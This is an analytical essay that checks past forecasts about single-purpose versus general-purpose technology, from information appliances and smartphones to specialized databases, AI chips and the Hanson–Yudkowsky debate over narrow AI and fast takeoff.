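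Norman based his forecast on the history of household motors, according to McClellan (1998) in *Designs on a PC-free future*. Homes had gone from sharing one motor among appliances to having a motor built into each, and people had stopped noticing them. Norman expected computing power to spread into tools in the same way, while big desktop machines became a kind of infrastructure. He told a London audience that they would use the PC less and less, and "at some point you will just stop using it". He had a stake in the outcome, since the consultancy he had co-founded had clients among the start-ups developing computing appliances, and some paid it in stock.

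The analogy between computers and electric motors worked for computers that control machinery. A washing machine or a car contains processors that its owner never thinks about. Norman meant embedded computers like these when he announced in *Appliances of the Future* (2002) that the era of the invisible computer had arrived. The analogy failed for tasks that only involve handling information, such as writing a letter or finding a route. A blender needs a motor under the blades, and moving a shared motor between attachments is a nuisance, but a computer can switch from letters to maps in a second, and the second program costs its owner little or nothing. The analogy is also weaker because motors improved slowly, as Thompson and Spanuth stressed, while computers in the 1990s were improving very fast.

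Norman's point about the business model also applied to appliances. In "Simplicity Is Highly Overrated," a 2007 column for the magazine *Interactions*, he described a German toaster on sale in South Korea for about $250, with a motor to lower the bread and a panel of cryptic icons. He concluded, "Make it simple and people won't buy." Makers of single-purpose devices have the same reason to add features as software companies, and a device with one purpose can still be hard to use.

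### IDC's numbers and the web terminal

In June 1998 the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) forecast that shipments of web-connected devices other than PCs would nearly match those of PCs by 2002 and pass them by 2004 or 2005. PCs had made up 96% of the Internet access devices shipped in the United States in 1997, according to ESJ's *A New Class of Customers Is on the Way*. In February 2000, IDC's *New Internet access devices to surpass consumer PCs in shipments in 2002* forecast that US shipments of consumer information appliances would outnumber those of consumer PCs by 2002. Worldwide, IDC expected 89 million appliances in 2004, up from 11 million in 1999, or growth of about 52% a year.

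IDC's broad category included game consoles with Internet access, television set-top boxes, smart handheld devices and web terminals, which were self-contained devices for browsing and e-mail. Linux Today's *Internet Appliances To Surpass PCs In 2002* gives Sega's Dreamcast, Microsoft's WebTV and 3Com's Palm VII as examples of the first three. Web terminals received most of the publicity and came closest to Norman's idea, but they made up very few of the sales.

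Netpliance, a Texas company, sold a web terminal called the i-Opener for $99 and charged $21.95 a month for Internet access. *Netpliance Misses the Clue Train* (Webster, 2000) reports that each machine cost the company as much as $300, so Netpliance could need more than nine months of a customer's fees to recover its loss on the hardware. The i-Opener was a general-purpose computer whose software blocked most of its uses, and hobbyists then found that a small cable would turn it into an ordinary PC. They bought the machines, often several at a time, with no intention of subscribing, according to *NetPliance hobbles i-Opener $99 PC hack* (The Register, 2000).

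Netpliance disabled the modification in new units but gave up the product in January 2001. The Internet provider EarthLink took over its subscribers. InternetNews' *3Com's Restructuring Claims Audrey, Kerbango* put their number at 53,000, a figure that its earlier report, *EarthLink Agrees To Buy Netpliance Subscribers*, had called a rumor.

3Com, the networking company that had sold the Palm organizer, did no better with Audrey, a $500 device for the kitchen counter with a touch screen and a dial for choosing websites. In March 2001, after Audrey had been on sale for about six months, the company announced that it was withdrawing it. An analyst quoted by Franklin Paul of Reuters said that people would not pay $500 or $600 for such a device when they could buy a low-end PC. 3Com had little room to cut the price, because screens were expensive to make, even for a single-purpose device. IDC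 had forecast US sales of 220,000 for this kind of appliance in 2000, but its preliminary count was below 200,000.

IDC responded by raising its forecast for the wider category to more than $44 billion in shipments in 2005, according to ClickZ's *Internet Appliances Shaking Off Dust, Confusion*. The firm expected handhelds, television devices and game machines to make up 85% of that value. IDC analyst Bryan Ma blamed the disappointment on inconsistent naming, which he said had led people to judge the whole market by web terminals.

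Whether appliances passed PCs in 2002 depends on console sales. Americans bought 13.8 million consoles that year, including 8.4 million PlayStation 2s, 3.2 million Xboxes and 2.3 million GameCubes, according to sales data on Install Base Forum. ClickZ's *Other Priorities Send PC Market Tumbling* gave IDC's projection for home PCs as 11.6 million. That was probably too low, because Vision Systems' *PC shipments expected to grow 4.7% this year* reported that by mid-2002 IDC expected US consumer sales to grow by 7.6%. Applying that rate to IDC's estimate for 2001 gives about 15.2 million.

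Handhelds could have made up the difference. Worldwide shipments were 12.1 million in 2002, and consumers bought about 70% of them, according to CIOL's *PDA sales slump, low corporate demand*. If only a sixth of those consumers were American, consoles and handhelds together outsold home PCs even on the higher estimate. But the comparison counts every console that could go online, and in 2002 few owners had connected theirs. The forecast was therefore probably right about shipments, on a generous count, but wrong if taken to mean that people would use appliances instead of PCs, because families that bought a PlayStation still did their e-mail on a computer.

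The worldwide forecast of 89 million for 2004 is harder to judge because it depends on which consoles and phones are counted. It looks optimistic, since it required rapid growth and handheld shipments fell by 9.1% in 2002. A count by a rival firm, Cahners In-Stat, was a better guide to the future. It included mobile phones among Internet access devices and found that PCs and phones made up just over 93% of the total, according to HispanicAd's *Internet Access Device Market To Grow 41.6% In 5 Years*.

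### Odlyzko's objection

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, had already argued in *The visible problems of the invisible computer* (1999) that information appliances would sell without making life simpler. He took the advocates' predictions separately, agreeing that appliances would multiply, denying that they would end the frustrations of the PC, and answering "maybe" to whether the dominance of the PC and Microsoft would end.

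Odlyzko objected to the system as a whole. Norman's appliances had to share information, so a household would own a network even if each device on it was simple. Odlyzko estimated that a middle-class American home already contained about 40 microprocessors, nearly all isolated, and might one day contain 400 that communicated. That would raise the number of possible pairs from 780 to 79,800. When a PC malfunctions, its owner restarts one machine, but in a networked house the fault could be in any of hundreds of devices, or in a neighbor's. Odlyzko cited a *Newsweek* story about Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, a critic of the PC, who sent a document to the printer in the next room. Nothing came out, and Joy eventually decided it had probably printed at his other house across town.

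Norman had recognized the problem and expected a worldwide agreement on common infrastructure to solve it. Odlyzko doubted that companies would concentrate on this, because customers chose new features over ease of use. His best evidence was the video recorder. Millions of owners never set the clock and only played rented or bought tapes, yet cheaper play-only machines sold poorly. Buyers valued flexibility they didn't use, which helps explain why they preferred a cheap PC to Audrey.

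Odlyzko's predictions have held up well. IDC counted 871.8 million smart home devices shipped in 2022. The industry released Matter, a common standard intended to make such devices work together, only that year, more than two decades after Norman had called for agreement. "Maybe" was also a fair answer about the PC. Worldwide shipments were 131.7 million in 2000, and IDC forecast 265.4 million for 2024, so people did not stop using PCs, although phones became the more common way to go online. Odlyzko did not foresee that phones would absorb so many of the appliances. He thought the PC was the natural candidate to coordinate them.

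### The Rieses against the smartphone

Al Ries and his daughter Laura, American branding consultants, defended single-purpose devices by arguing that "divergence", the splitting of a product category into new ones, almost always wins over "convergence", the combining of functions in one product. In *Consider Divergence*, a 2005 article for the *Financial Times*, Al Ries wrote that combination devices "invariably end up as niche, not mainstream products". He dismissed the idea that a phone with a music player would replace Apple's iPod.

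He relied heavily on the past record, which strongly supported his argument. Inventors had promised flying cars since 1906. Microsoft had paid $425 million for WebTV and then spent more than half a billion dollars on it, with dismal results. In 1992 John Sculley, then chairman of Apple, had predicted that computers, consumer electronics, communications and information would converge into a $3.5 trillion business within a decade, which clearly had not happened. Smartphones still made up less than 6% of mobile phone sales in early 2005, despite years of publicity.

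The Rieses explained this record by arguing that different groups of customers want different things, so a product that serves them all has to compromise, and a competitor can win each group with something better. Al Ries compared the process to Darwin's account of species branching from a common ancestor. He said the mainframe had given rise to personal computers, laptops and handhelds, and the wired telephone to cordless phones, cellphones and satellite phones.

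These examples don't support the conclusion very well. A laptop differs from a mainframe in size, price and buyers, but both run whatever programs their owners install. The computer had branched into several kinds of general-purpose machine. Al Ries also allowed a larger exception than he seems to have realized. He accepted that camera phones sold because they were convenient, and said that some convergence happens whenever convenience is a major issue. Convenience is a major issue for almost anything a person has to carry.

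Henry Jenkins, a media scholar, answered the Rieses in *Convergence and Divergence* (2006). He agreed that no single device would take over all media, and called the expectation that one would the "black box fallacy". But he pointed out that it was already hard to buy a phone that only made calls, and that camera phones, unlike flying boats, had become popular. By convergence, Jenkins meant that the same stories, songs and images would flow across many devices, so the number of devices could grow while each took on more functions. This describes a present-day household, with its phones, laptops and televisions, better than either a single device for everything or a separate device for each function.

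Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007. That March, in a comment on the blog post *iPhone is the acid test for convergence*, Al Ries doubted that people would give up keyboards for touch screens. In June he wrote a column in *Advertising Age* called "Why the iPhone Will Fail". Gruber (2007) answered with a $20 bet that Ries would own an iPhone by the end of the summer. Laura Ries, in *iPhone predictions* (2007), expected brisk early sales but no long-term success, and promised to buy the marketing writer Seth Godin an iPhone if she was wrong. In *What is driving the iPhone hype?* (2007) she called the iPhone "likely to be the biggest flop of the 21st century". She argued that any all-in-one device would have a short battery life and be too large, too expensive and difficult to use.

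The first sales figures seemed to support her. In *iPhone 3G* (2008) she reported that Apple had sold 32.8 million iPods and only 4.0 million iPhones in the six months to March 2008, and she called the iPhone a niche product. But by October Apple had shipped its ten millionth iPhone of the year, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008). It sold 25 million in 2009. Some optimists were wrong too. In June 2007 the analyst Gene Munster had predicted that Apple would be selling 45 million iPhones a year within two years, and Fortune's *Gene Munster sees his own shadow* (2010) notes that the 2009 total was 20 million short. By 2015 Apple was selling more than 200 million a year.

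In 2008 Laura Ries reclassified the iPhone, writing that the second model was "about divergence" because satellite positioning and faster Internet access made it a new kind of device. But it did everything the first model did and more, so by her original definition it was an even clearer case of convergence. In *Can 17 million iPhone users be crazy?* (2009), she asked whether she had been wrong and answered, "Probably so." She credited the iPhone's success to apps, advised Apple to concentrate on fewer functions, and saw small, cheap laptops called netbooks as the real threat. Both Rieses' forecasts about the iPhone failed, and reclassifying it afterwards doesn't change that, although her remark about apps deserves separate treatment.

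### What the phone absorbed

The iPod, the Rieses' favorite example, sold well for a few more years. According to Statista's *Apple iPod sales*, sales fell from nearly 55 million in 2008 to 14.4 million in 2014, when the iPod accounted for 1.25% of Apple's revenue. According to Fortune's *Apple discontinues its last iPod model* (2022), Apple began phasing out models that year and ended the line in May 2022. The last model, the iPod Touch, was a general-purpose device, which Laura Ries had described in 2007 as a smaller iPhone without the phone. In its announcement, *The music lives on* (2022), Apple explained that carrying a music library was now a feature of its phones, watches, tablets and computers.

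Compact cameras fell even further. Manufacturers shipped 108.5 million in 2010 and 2.4 million in 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *The compact camera came back from the dead*. Shipments had recovered by about 30% in 2025, PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) reported. Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses fell less. They made up 7.0 million of the 9.44 million cameras shipped in 2025, according to Capture's *The photography resurgence is real*, although total shipments had once exceeded 120 million a year.

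Al Ries's *Advertising Age* column listed five successes for divergence: the digital camera, the plasma television, the wireless e-mail device, the personal video recorder and the GPS navigation unit. Birchtree's *The iPhone Will be a Failure* observes that the iPhone "decimated" all of them except the television. This slightly overstates the phone's effect, since streaming services did more to displace the video recorder. Laura Ries's longer 2009 list held up better because it also included laptops, game consoles and digital SLR cameras. People still buy laptops and consoles separately, and photographers have moved from SLRs to mirrorless cameras, which are just as specialized.

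The single-purpose devices that survived mostly depend on hardware that won't fit in a phone. A camera with a large sensor needs a large lens, and a television needs a large screen. Dedicated e-readers were already on sale in 1998, when Norman's interviewer mentioned the Softbook and the Rocket eBook. They are still sold because their paper-like screens are easy to read in sunlight and use very little power. Music players and navigation units didn't need hardware that was too big for a phone. Phones already had a screen, a battery and a processor, so adding either function took only a cheap component or some software. In the cost model for specialists, the phone's owner had already paid for the generalist, so a separate device had to be much better to be worth buying.

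Game consoles survived with the help of good controllers and exclusive games, but they also became less specialized. Al Ries had cited the portable game player as a new category that split off from the home console. In 2017 Nintendo combined the two in the Switch, which can be played as a handheld or connected to a television.

### Apps as information appliances

Some readers of Norman thought the smartphone had proved him half right. Porst (2009), in *The Invisible Computer*, observed that the iPhone was a full computer whose programs tended to be simple and single-purpose. He called it a box containing a bunch of information appliances, which traded the simplicity of one object per task for that of carrying only one object. Laura Ries's claim that iPhone users were hooked on apps, not convergence, rests on the same observation.

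Norman had considered something similar in 1998 and judged it second best. At Apple he had worked on "activity-based computing", in which a PC would gather the tools and documents for one activity, such as paying bills, in one space and hide everything else. He thought this would improve the PC but leave its main faults, since every activity would still use the same screen, keyboard and pointing device. He preferred a separate machine for each activity, perhaps a banking device with its own check printer. Buyers chose the approach he had ranked second, partly because a touch screen weakened his objection. It can show piano keys for one app and a calculator keypad for the next, though neither feels like physical keys.

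Early apps also fell short of Norman's definition. A reader who was writing a thesis about an iPhone app commented on Porst's post that Norman's appliances were supposed to share information easily, which iPhone apps could hardly do in 2009. Porst thought online services would solve this, and they largely have. Simplicity was harder to preserve. In 2015, Norman and the interface designer Bruce Tognazzini complained that users could no longer tell from the screen what a device could do or whether to tap, swipe or press (quoted in *Usability on Mobile Is Getting Worse*, ignore the code, 2015).

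Norman was right that most people would prefer small tools built around an activity to a program with a thousand commands, but wrong that this required separate machines. The part of the design he overlooked is closer to Odlyzko's 1999 recommendation that experts administer people's devices remotely, isolate the operating system from the applications and test each application before anyone installs it. Odlyzko imagined an outside contractor doing this for a household. Apple does much of it for every iPhone through the App Store, so people can add hundreds of specialized programs to a general-purpose computer without maintaining it themselves.

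## Specialized databases and processors, 2005 to 2026

In 2005 Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT, began arguing that companies would replace their all-purpose databases with a collection of specialized ones. He had helped build Ingres, one of the two prototypes from which the main commercial databases descend, and had later created Postgres.

### Rows and columns

A database engine is the program that stores an organization's records, finds the ones a user asks for and keeps them consistent while many people change them at once. Since the 1980s most engines have used the relational model, which puts data in tables, and SQL, a language in which the user describes the result and the engine works out the steps. A shop's table of orders might look like this:

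| Order | Customer | State | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | TX | $40 |
| 2 | Ben | CA | $25 |
| 3 | Carla | TX | $60 |
| 4 | Dev | NY | $15 |

Suppose the owner wants the total for Texas, which is $100. A row store keeps each order together on the disk (1, Ana, TX, 40, then 2, Ben, CA, 25), so it reads all 16 values. A column store keeps all the order numbers together, then all the customers, all the states and all the amounts, so it reads only the states and amounts, or eight values. The advantage grows with the number of columns in the table. If a retailer's table has 100 columns of equal size, a column store reads a fiftieth of the data for a query that needs two of them.

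Adding an order takes less work in a row store, which writes one record in one place, than in a column store, which has to put four values in four places. Row storage therefore suits transaction processing, such as taking orders and moving money. Column storage suits data warehouses, the large collections of past records that companies search for trends.

Columns also compress better because neighboring values are of the same type. Stonebraker and Çetintemel (2005), in *One Size Fits All*, give the example of US states, which transaction systems usually store as two characters, or 16 bits, although six bits are enough to number all 50.

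### Four versions of the forecast

In that paper, Stonebraker and Çetintemel predicted that the database market would split into independent engines, some of which might share a front end for interpreting queries. Their main evidence came from a mutual fund company that wanted to know when its stock price feeds were running late. The program had to watch 4,500 securities and raise an alert if a busy one went more than five seconds without a new price, or a quiet one more than 60 seconds.

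StreamBase, an engine built for streams of messages, handled 160,000 messages a second on a single PC, while a popular relational database handled 900. One reason was that the relational database stored each message before examining it, while StreamBase examined messages in memory as they passed. Both researchers were affiliated with the company that sold StreamBase, and its engineers programmed both sides of the comparison, so the 178-fold difference probably overstates StreamBase's advantage.

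Two years later, *The End of an Architectural Era* (Stonebraker, Madden and colleagues, 2007) extended the argument to transaction processing, the original purpose of relational databases. Its prototype, H-Store, kept all its data in memory and ran each transaction to completion before starting the next, so it didn't need locks to stop transactions from interfering with one another. It also kept no permanent log on disk, on the assumption that a second machine would hold a copy of the data. On a partial version of TPC-C, a standard test that simulates a wholesaler's orders and payments, H-Store completed 70,416 transactions a second, more than 82 times the 850 that a commercial database completed on the same hardware.

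That comparison favored H-Store in two ways. The commercial database spent about two-thirds of its time on logging, which protects data in a crash, while H-Store ran without the second machine meant to protect its data. The researchers estimated that the commercial system would have reached about 2,500 transactions a second without logging, which would have reduced H-Store's lead to a factor of 28. They had also rearranged the test's transactions by hand to run without the usual coordination between machines, and they doubted that a program could have worked out the changes automatically.

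Stonebraker and colleagues predicted that at least five kinds of specialized engines would replace all-purpose database systems. They argued that SQL was "not the answer" and that each new engine could choose its own data model. They expected 15 years of upheaval, which would have ended in 2022.

In *Technical Perspective* in 2008, Stonebraker gave a longer time frame, expecting specialized systems to dominate several areas "over the next couple of decades" among users who cared about performance. He wrote that a specialized design could outperform the traditional one by a factor of 25 to 50 in every major market. In a later blog post for Communications of the ACM, he put the advantage at a factor of about 50 in almost any market and said the old systems belonged in a "home for tired software."

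Both statements made an exception for free, open-source databases. In 2008 Stonebraker noted that they were gaining market share at the low end, and in the blog post he recommended them to anyone who didn't care about performance. He also disclosed ties to four startups that made or used database technology. Kellblog's *Stonebraker's "One Size Fits All" Papers* lists StreamBase and the column-store vendor Vertica among the companies he had co-founded.

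### How each market turned out

Stonebraker has since reviewed most of these markets with Andrew Pavlo, a database researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 2024 paper, *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*, surveyed two decades of databases and found that the relational model and SQL still dominated. Most of the outcomes below come from that paper.

| Market | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
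|---|---|---|---|
| Data warehouses | Column stores will replace row stores | All active vendors switched to column storage | Held |
| Transactions | In-memory engines like H-Store will replace the old systems | Few companies adopted them | Failed |
| Message streams | Separate engines will thrive | They found a market, but some added SQL | Held in part |
| Text search | Separate engines will stay well ahead | They still lead the market, but relational systems have nearly caught up | Held in part |
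| Scientific arrays | Engines built around arrays will win | Scientists prefer them, but the market is small | Held |
| XML documents | Specialized engines will beat relational ones | They did not displace relational databases | Failed |
| Graphs | Column stores or graph engines will beat row stores | Graph engines remain a niche, and relational systems often outperform them | Held in part |

Data warehouses are the clearest success. Established vendors rebuilt their products around column storage, and newcomers such as Snowflake, Amazon's Redshift and Google's BigQuery used it from the start. The startups that had promoted column storage did not necessarily benefit for long. By 2024 Stonebraker and Pavlo were listing Vertica among the "legacy" vendors under price pressure from cheap cloud storage.

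The transaction forecast failed mainly because existing databases were good enough. Companies were much more reluctant to replace transaction systems than data warehouses, because a company can't take its customers' money when its transaction system fails, while a warehouse failure may only inconvenience an analyst. Stonebraker and Pavlo add that the makers of the new engines had expected more companies to keep whole databases in memory. Instead, flash storage became cheaper and faster while memory remained expensive.

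Some of the new engines also performed badly when a transaction involved several machines. In TPC-C, 10% of new orders need stock from another warehouse, whose records may be on a different machine. DBMS Musings (2012), a blog by database researchers at Yale, reported that none of the new technologies could handle that share while keeping full transaction guarantees. The Yale group's prototype, Calvin, then did so at 500,000 orders a second on rented cloud machines, in experiments that cost less than $300. The technical obstacle could therefore be overcome, and the reluctance to migrate probably mattered more.

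The leading text search systems are still specialized ones, Elasticsearch and Solr. The search features of the main relational databases now generally match theirs, though they are often clumsier to use. In 2005 Stonebraker and Çetintemel cited Google's purpose-built file system as evidence that conventional databases didn't suit text search. Google later built Spanner, a relational database that is now the primary one for many of its internal applications.

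Stonebraker's evidence on XML, a format for structured documents, was thin. He relied on a private communication from Dave Kellogg, who ran a company that sold an XML database. A stronger challenge to relational systems came from document databases such as MongoDB, which store nested records in a format called JSON. In the late 2000s their makers told developers that SQL was slow and that most applications didn't need strict transactions. Document databases survived, largely by becoming more general. By the end of the 2010s nearly all of them had added a language like SQL, and MongoDB followed in 2021. Many also added strict transactions. The SQL standard gained support for JSON in 2016.

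### How vector search became a feature

Vector databases are a newer case that Stonebraker's early forecasts did not cover. An AI model can turn a passage of text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To search by meaning, the system converts the user's question into an embedding and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. With 10 million passages and 1,000 numbers each, comparing the question with every passage takes about 10 billion multiplications. Vector databases avoid most of that work by using an index that quickly finds likely matches, though it occasionally misses the closest one.

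Demand for vector search rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and investors backed specialized companies such as Pinecone. In less than a year, the makers of several relational databases had added vector search too, mostly by using open-source libraries. Stonebraker and Pavlo argue that a vector index is a feature that doesn't require a new kind of system, and they expect relational databases to make specialized vector databases unnecessary.

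In the webcast *Data 2025* (Pavlo, Stonebraker and Feng, 2025), Pavlo contrasted this with column storage, which had forced vendors to make fundamental changes to their engines. The comparison suggests that vendors can absorb a specialist's advantage quickly when it lies in a part they can add to their own systems, and slowly when it depends on the design of the whole system. JSON support, which took relational vendors several years, falls in between.

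It can also be worth adding a specialized system's feature to a general-purpose database when the added version is worse. Pavlo thought that dedicated vector databases did some things much better than pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, but guessed that pgvector was good enough for 99% of people. Stonebraker pointed out that sophisticated vector indexes slow down badly when they outgrow memory and are very hard to update. Storing the index in the same system as the data at least makes it easier to keep the two consistent.

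Use of vector search in general-purpose databases is still modest. According to Datadog's *State of Postgres* (2026), which draws on the monitoring company's own customers, use of pgvector grew by 24% between December 2025 and May 2026, but fewer than 6% of organizations had a vector index in PostgreSQL. The speed with which vendors added vector search shows that the specialists were easy to copy, but it isn't evidence that most of their customers have moved.

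### PostgreSQL and the low-end exception

PostgreSQL, the open-source descendant of Stonebraker's Postgres, is among the systems he had recommended to people who didn't care about performance. It has become the most common choice for new applications. Datadog found that the share of organizations running it in production rose from 54% in July 2024 to 60% in May 2026, more than for any other transactional database. Pulse reports that 55.6% of developers who answered Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had used it, up from 48.7% a year earlier. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) also ranked it the most desired and most admired database.

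Older commercial systems still lead PostgreSQL in the DB-Engines ranking, a broader measure that combines search interest, job postings, professional profiles and online discussion. In January 2026 PostgreSQL ranked fourth, behind Oracle, MySQL and Microsoft SQL Server, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World's Most Popular Databases* (2026). Redgate's *DB-Engines* (2026) reported that PostgreSQL then gained more than any other database in the first half of the year. Databricks, Microsoft Fabric and Snowflake, which companies use mainly for analysis, were also among the five largest gainers, so specialized databases have kept growing alongside a general-purpose one.

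Datadog's measurements help explain why a much faster engine attracted so few buyers. During transactions, PostgreSQL spent 56% of its time waiting for the application to send the next query and only 37% on its own work. An engine that did that work 50 times as fast would cut the total time by only about 36%, which is little benefit to users whose free database is already fast enough.

PostgreSQL also lets outside developers add specialized features through extensions. About half of the production installations in Datadog's data run at least one extension from outside the standard package, and 8% use PostGIS, which handles maps and locations. In the 2025 webcast, Stonebraker said that Postgres "has and will continue to take over the world," because all the major cloud companies had adopted its interface. His earlier forecasts had made an exception for the low end, which turned out to be a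 large part of the market.

### Is a column store a specialist?

Column stores are hard to classify as specialized or general. They suit one type of work, analyzing large numbers of stored records, and are a poor choice for processing payments. But they can analyze sales, hospital admissions or flight delays equally well, and their users write ordinary SQL.

The answer also depends on which of Stonebraker's forecasts is being judged. In 2005 he allowed for separate engines behind a shared front end, which fits a company that now runs PostgreSQL for its orders and Snowflake for its reports. In 2007 he expected the new engines to move away from SQL, and often from tables as well. Data warehouses did adopt specialized engines, as he forecast, but they still use SQL.

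Keeping SQL probably helped column stores spread, since analysts could still use the language they knew while the vendor replaced the underlying storage. H-Store, by contrast, required users to specify every type of transaction in advance. The 2008 forecast runs until about 2028, but specialized systems would have to take over more than data warehouses and a few small markets to dominate "several" areas in any important sense.

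### Hennessy and Patterson's forecast for processors

John Hennessy and David Patterson made a similar forecast for hardware in their 2018 Turing lecture, published the next year as *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. They expected most future gains to come from domain-specific processors, which are programmable but designed for one class of work, and predicted an explosion of new designs over the next decade.

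Their argument rested on the slowdown of general-purpose processors. For years, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without using more power per unit of area. Once that stopped, faster chips would have overheated, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work. By Hennessy and Patterson's figures, performance improved by 52% a year in the fastest period and only about 3% a year in the last.

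A specialized chip can still gain by spending less of its energy on fetching and scheduling instructions and more on arithmetic. Hennessy and Patterson's main example was Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), whose first version had a grid of 65,536 simple multipliers for running neural networks. They reported that it ran a typical mix of Google's work 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor. By the catch-up formula, a general-purpose chip would close that gap in eight years if it improved at 52% a year, but would take more than a century at 3% a year.

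However, slow improvement in general-purpose processors is not enough to make a specialized chip profitable, as the history of database hardware shows. Britton-Lee sold the first commercial database accelerator in 1981, and Teradata built special network hardware for sorting records. Teradata later replaced its hardware with software, and Stonebraker and Pavlo report that all other custom database hardware of the 1980s failed. Like the Lisp machine, these products had to compete with rapidly improving general-purpose computers.

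Most database accelerators have continued to struggle even though general-purpose processors now improve slowly. Stonebraker and Pavlo estimate that a custom chip costs $50–100 million to develop, which only the large cloud companies can justify. If such a chip cost $75 million and saved $500 per server, its owner would need 150,000 servers to break even. As in Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialized chip needs volume as well as a performance advantage. Database software also has to be adapted to the chip, and few software companies will do that for hardware that hardly anyone owns.

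### AI chips and the graphics processor

AI gave specialized processors the sales volume that databases had not. The graphics processor maker Nvidia reported $51.2 billion in data center revenue for the three months to October 2025. That month Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which until then had mostly served Google and smaller cloud customers. Companies with narrower designs had more mixed results. The British AI chip maker Graphcore struggled to win customers before SoftBank bought it in 2024. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, whose chips run language models but don't train them, and hired its founder.

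Hennessy and Patterson counted graphics processors as domain-specific designs, so by their definition the forecast has already come true in AI. The forecast period runs until about 2028, so the outcome for computing as a whole is still undecided.

The success of graphics processors is weaker evidence for narrow chips in general. A graphics processor is more specialized than an ordinary processor because it is fast only when a program applies the same operations to many pieces of data at once, but a great many tasks can be done this way. By 2018 people were using these chips for games, scientific simulations and neural networks, and Pavlo was inviting the makers of graphics-processor databases to speak at Carnegie Mellon. The graphics processor could already perform a wider range of tasks than the TPU, which made it closer to a general-purpose chip.

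The TPU has also become less specialized. The first version could only run neural networks that Google had trained on other hardware, but the second, which Google announced in 2017, could also train them. Its designers made the second version somewhat more complex so that it could do a much larger share of the work.

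## Forecasts that AI would arrive as many narrow systems, 2008 to 2019

The neural networks that ran on Google's first TPUs were also specialized. One translated sentences, another helped rank search results, and the ones that beat a Go champion in 2016 could only play Go. Most AI at the time was similarly specialized, and several forecasters expected more capable AI to consist of many such systems, or of many separately built parts.

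Forecasters had good evidence that AI would arrive as many narrow systems. Developers usually trained a network on examples labeled with the right answers for one task, and the network learned only that task. A network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories had 1,000 outputs, one per category, so it could not produce a translation or a chess move. In 2015 Google's DeepMind laboratory published a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It used the same design for every game, but the researchers trained a new network for each one. Networks also tended to lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

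Skills did carry over between closely related tasks. A developer who wanted to classify medical scans could start with a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrain it on a few thousand scans. This took less time and fewer examples than training from scratch, but the retrained network still did only one job.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the value of content

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts from the debate and some later ones. Specialization was a secondary subject, but Hanson's answer depended on the idea that intelligence has many parts, each of which takes work to build.

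Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve those tools until it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had planned from the start to use computers to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". In a 2010 post he applied the same reasoning to minds, which he compared to cities. He argued that nobody could design a vastly better New York from a theory of cities, because a city works well only when people get many details right.

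Hanson also defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand. He thought researchers overrated the architecture of AI programs and underrated their content. If knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed, Hanson wrote, "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge", because no other source came close to it in size and scope.

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else. His main reason was recursion. An AI that found a better method for storing and retrieving memories could use it to improve its own memory, then tackle the next problem with a better mind. He thought people underestimated this because they can't observe the algorithms in their own brains.

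He dismissed Cyc and proposed a test: replace all the English names in a program with arbitrary symbols and see what it could still do. He said Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc could do only a little arithmetic and logic. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability for AI researchers to pursue first.

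Judging by the language models developed since, Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, but developers obtained it by training on ordinary text and made little use of Cyc's hand-written assertions. Yudkowsky correctly said that typing in facts would not produce a capable AI. But he also dismissed stored human statements as "fake knowledge", and such statements proved to be excellent training material once a learning algorithm could use them.

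The fast, local jump in AI capability that Yudkowsky forecast has not happened so far. Language models took years, large teams and rapidly growing amounts of computation to develop, and several companies reached similar levels within months of one another. He gave no date, so the jump could still happen.

Hanson kept to his view during the 2010s. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he called a very fast takeoff "very unlikely", mainly because the human brain appears to consist of many modules with different structures. Asya Bergal interviewed him three years later and reported that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, while she gave 50 years as the figure from AI researchers (Bergal 2019).

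Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed again over DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky said that its successor AlphaZero was strong evidence against Hanson, whose position implied that an AI would have to duplicate the accumulated work of human civilization. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Language models are the obvious candidate for a second large advance. They greatly widened what one system could do, but did so through a series of increasingly large models over several years, so it is debatable whether they count as one large advance or many moderate ones.

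### The One Hundred Year Study

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, records the consensus at the time. The study, based at Stanford, convenes a new panel every five years. The first panel's 17 members, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, considered how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030.

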